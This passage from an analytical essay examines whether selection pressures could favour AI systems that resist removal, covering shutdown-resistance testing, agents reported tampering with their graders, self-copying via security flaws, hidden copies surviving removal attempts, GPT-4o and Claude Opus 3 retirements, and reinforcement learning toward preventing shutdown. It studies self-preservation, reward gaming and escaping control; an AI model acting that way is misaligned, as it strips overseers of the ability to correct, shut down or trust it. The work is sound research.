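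Breeders also need to recognise the trait they want to remove. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a system resists shutdown in one situation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random situations has a 90 per cent chance of missing the resistance. The systems may also interfere with the test. Lo and Zhao report that in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

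Researchers also disagree about who the breeders are. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to thousands of medieval farmers producing crop varieties without a central programme. He argues that breeders with different aims will pull AI systems in different directions, making it less likely that one selfish type will win.

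Boudry's reply depends on the breeders disagreeing about the trait in question. Businesses may want software for many different purposes, but most of them will put off removing a system if doing so would interrupt their work. Together they would favour systems that are hard to remove, even though none of them wanted such systems. Darwin called this unconscious selection, and Boudry and Friederich mention it as a case between deliberate breeding and natural selection. It fits Hendrycks's example of the deeply embedded system better than either of those does.

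Even then, being hard to remove may not be enough. These invented figures compare two products in a market with a fixed number of customers, where a new installation needs a vacant place:

| Product | Years each installation lasts | New orders it brings in per year | Orders per installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to remove | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Hard to remove | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The product that is hard to remove lasts two and a half times as long but loses because it brings in new orders more slowly, just as a cautious animal can lose to one that breeds faster. Customers who have struggled to remove a system may warn others against it. The hard-to-remove product would win if it brought in 0.3 orders a year instead of 0.2. The argument therefore needs evidence about both how long customers keep a product and what they buy next.

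### When systems copy themselves

Everyone in this debate agrees that the danger would be greater if AI systems reproduced without human permission. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral, like farm animals that escape and start choosing their own mates. They accept that blind selection could then favour selfish systems. Boudry thinks it plausible that some systems will eventually escape, by accident or because someone releases them.

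Müller and colleagues consider this less remote. They cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. However, copying alone isn't enough for evolution. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because their copies don't vary. An escaped model that makes exact copies of its weights would also be a marginal case until something changed the copies in ways they could pass on.

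Once copies vary, attempts to remove them can make the problem worse. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this to antibiotics, which leave the most resistant bacteria alive. Suppose each attempt removes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of those that are good at hiding, and the population grows back between attempts. If one copy in 1,000 is good at hiding at the start, such copies make up about 1 per cent of the population after one attempt, 9 per cent after two and 50 per cent after three.

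The selection argument is strongest where an AI lineage's ability to avoid removal directly determines how many copies it leaves. Even then, a running copy won't necessarily protect itself, because the lineage might avoid removal most effectively by spreading to so many computers that losing any one copy hardly matters.

Boudry expects a long contest without a permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, replying that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. That is a reason to act before anyone has established the premises, but it isn't evidence for them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessments that could supply such evidence. Regulators would use measurable thresholds to assess how capable of evolution a deployed AI system is,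 in addition to asking whether the model is capable, biased or deceptive.

### What counts as an individual, and as its death

The theory also requires a decision about what is competing. For an animal, the body is the obvious unit, and its death is permanent. For an AI system there are at least three candidates:

| Unit | What ends it | How it multiplies | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
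| Running copy | Stopping the process | Someone starts another process from the same weights | Keeping the process running |
| Stored weights | Deleting every copy of the file | Someone copies the file | Having copies in many places |
| Model family | Developers abandoning it | Developers build new versions or distil it | Giving developers reasons to build on it |

Something that preserves one of these may not preserve the others. An operator can end thousands of running copies every day as their tasks finish, without making the family less successful. Starting a new copy is easy and reliable, so by the reasoning about annual and perennial plants, the survival of an existing copy is worth very little. The exception is a copy that has built up something the weights don't contain, such as notes from weeks of work on a project. Its survival is then worth the work a new copy would have to do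 to rebuild those notes, unless someone has saved them elsewhere.

It isn't clear that retiring a model counts as death either. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it can make past models available again. A retired model therefore resembles a dormant seed. Its share of the running population is zero while it is in storage, but it could return if someone restarted it. The commitment also means that Anthropic will keep a released model's weights whether or not the model does anything to preserve itself.

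Restarting matters most for the survival games, in which protecting oneself at a partner's expense can backfire unless the partner is easy to replace. A failed AI system is easy to replace if an operator restarts it immediately with its memory intact. Self-protection could still backfire if the restart takes a long time, or if the system loses what it had learned about working with its partner.

Players in the ordinary repeated games are assumed to keep the same strategy until the game ends. A company can replace the model behind an AI service at any time, so a partner that has always returned cooperation may stop doing so after an update. The other player would then have less reason to rely on the partner's past behaviour, even if the partner kept the same name and the relationship continued.

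### The retirements of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3

Users can affect how long a model stays available. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but it restored the older model for paying subscribers after users protested. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to newer models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some people had also become attached to the model, which was known for trying to please its users.

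OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on any given day. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. This fits Hendrycks's suggestion that a system will be harder to switch off if people depend on it for their wellbeing. But GPT-4o didn't have to do anything to preserve itself. A model can learn to please users because its training rewards answers that people like, and their attachment may then protect it as a side effect.

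The case also shows the difference between a model lasting longer and its traits spreading. For selection to favour the style people became attached to, later models would need to have more of it because GPT-4o had it. Keeping GPT-4o in one product for six more months doesn't establish that. If the protests had led OpenAI to make its next model less eager to please, GPT-4o would have lasted longer while the trait became rarer.

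Claude Opus 3 similarly benefited from its popularity. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* dates its retirement to 5 January 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic usually shuts older models down entirely but made an exception for Opus 3 because it was popular, without promising the same for future models. Anthropic's operating costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers, so each model it keeps uses resources that could go to another.

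In both cases the company made the final decision. Users could influence it, but they couldn't keep the model running themselves because neither company had published the weights. A company can also refuse to release a model that evades control in testing, so a tendency to evade control could keep a model from being released, even if it might help the model last longer once customers depend on it. These two models attracted unusual attention, so they don't show how often popularity delays a retirement.

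### Reinforcement learning and the replicator equation

The replicator equation can also describe how a single AI system learns. In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin studied a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats actions more often if they have earned rewards. The learner chooses each action i with probability p_i and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. If action i earns u_i, the learner raises that action's probability by

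θ u_i (1 − p_i),

where θ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. It reduces the probability of every other action by the fraction θu_i, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

An action therefore gains probability when the learner chooses it and loses probability when the learner chooses something else. Averaging over all the choices the learner might make, the expected change in p_i is

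θ p_i (u_i − ū),

where ū is the learner's average payoff. This is the replicator equation, with the probability of an action in place of a strategy's share of the population.

Suppose a learner chooses action A with probability 0.4 and action B with probability 0.6. A earns 0.8, B earns 0.3, and θ is 0.1. Choosing A raises A's probability by 0.048, and choosing B lowers it by 0.012. The expected change in A's probability is 0.4 × 0.048 − 0.6 × 0.012 = 0.012. The average payoff is 0.5, so the replicator equation gives the same answer, 0.1 × 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.012.

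If θ is small enough, good and bad luck average out, and the learner follows the replicator equation closely over any fixed period. Over unlimited time, however, the learner eventually settles on one action by chance, even in games where the equation would keep cycling.

The methods that developers use to train neural networks differ from this in an important way. A network typically gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Standard policy-gradient training, which adjusts the network in the direction that raises its expected reward, changes the score of action i in proportion to

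p_i (u_i − ū).

The extra factor p_i makes the network slow to learn about actions it rarely takes. In 2019, Daniel Hennes, Dustin Morrill and colleagues proposed neural replicator dynamics, which removes this factor. The scores then change in proportion to u_i − ū, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation.

With two actions and the same learning rate, the standard method changes the probabilities half as fast as the replicator equation when both actions are equally likely, and about 50 times more slowly when the better action has a probability of 1 per cent. The match with the replicator equation is also exact only if the network can adjust its scores in each situation separately, but in practice, training a network in one situation changes its behaviour in others.

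These results describe how likely a single learner is to take each action. An action "dies out" when the learner stops taking it, and no AI system disappears. Suppose a system in training can either accept shutdown and earn 0.3, or prevent it and earn 0.9 by continuing to work. Training will make it more likely to prevent shutdown. If its developers instead give it a payoff of 1 for accepting shutdown, training will make it more likely to accept. As in Omohundro's argument, continuing to run matters only because of the reward it brings.

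Shutdown during training doesn't remove anything from a population either. When a training episode ends early, the developers use the record of it to adjust the same network, which goes on to the next episode. The copy that stopped can influence later behaviour as much as one that kept running. If only systems that were still running got copied, a system that shut down before then would leave no successors, however much reward it had earned. That kind of selection requires several trained networks and something that determines which of them get copied.
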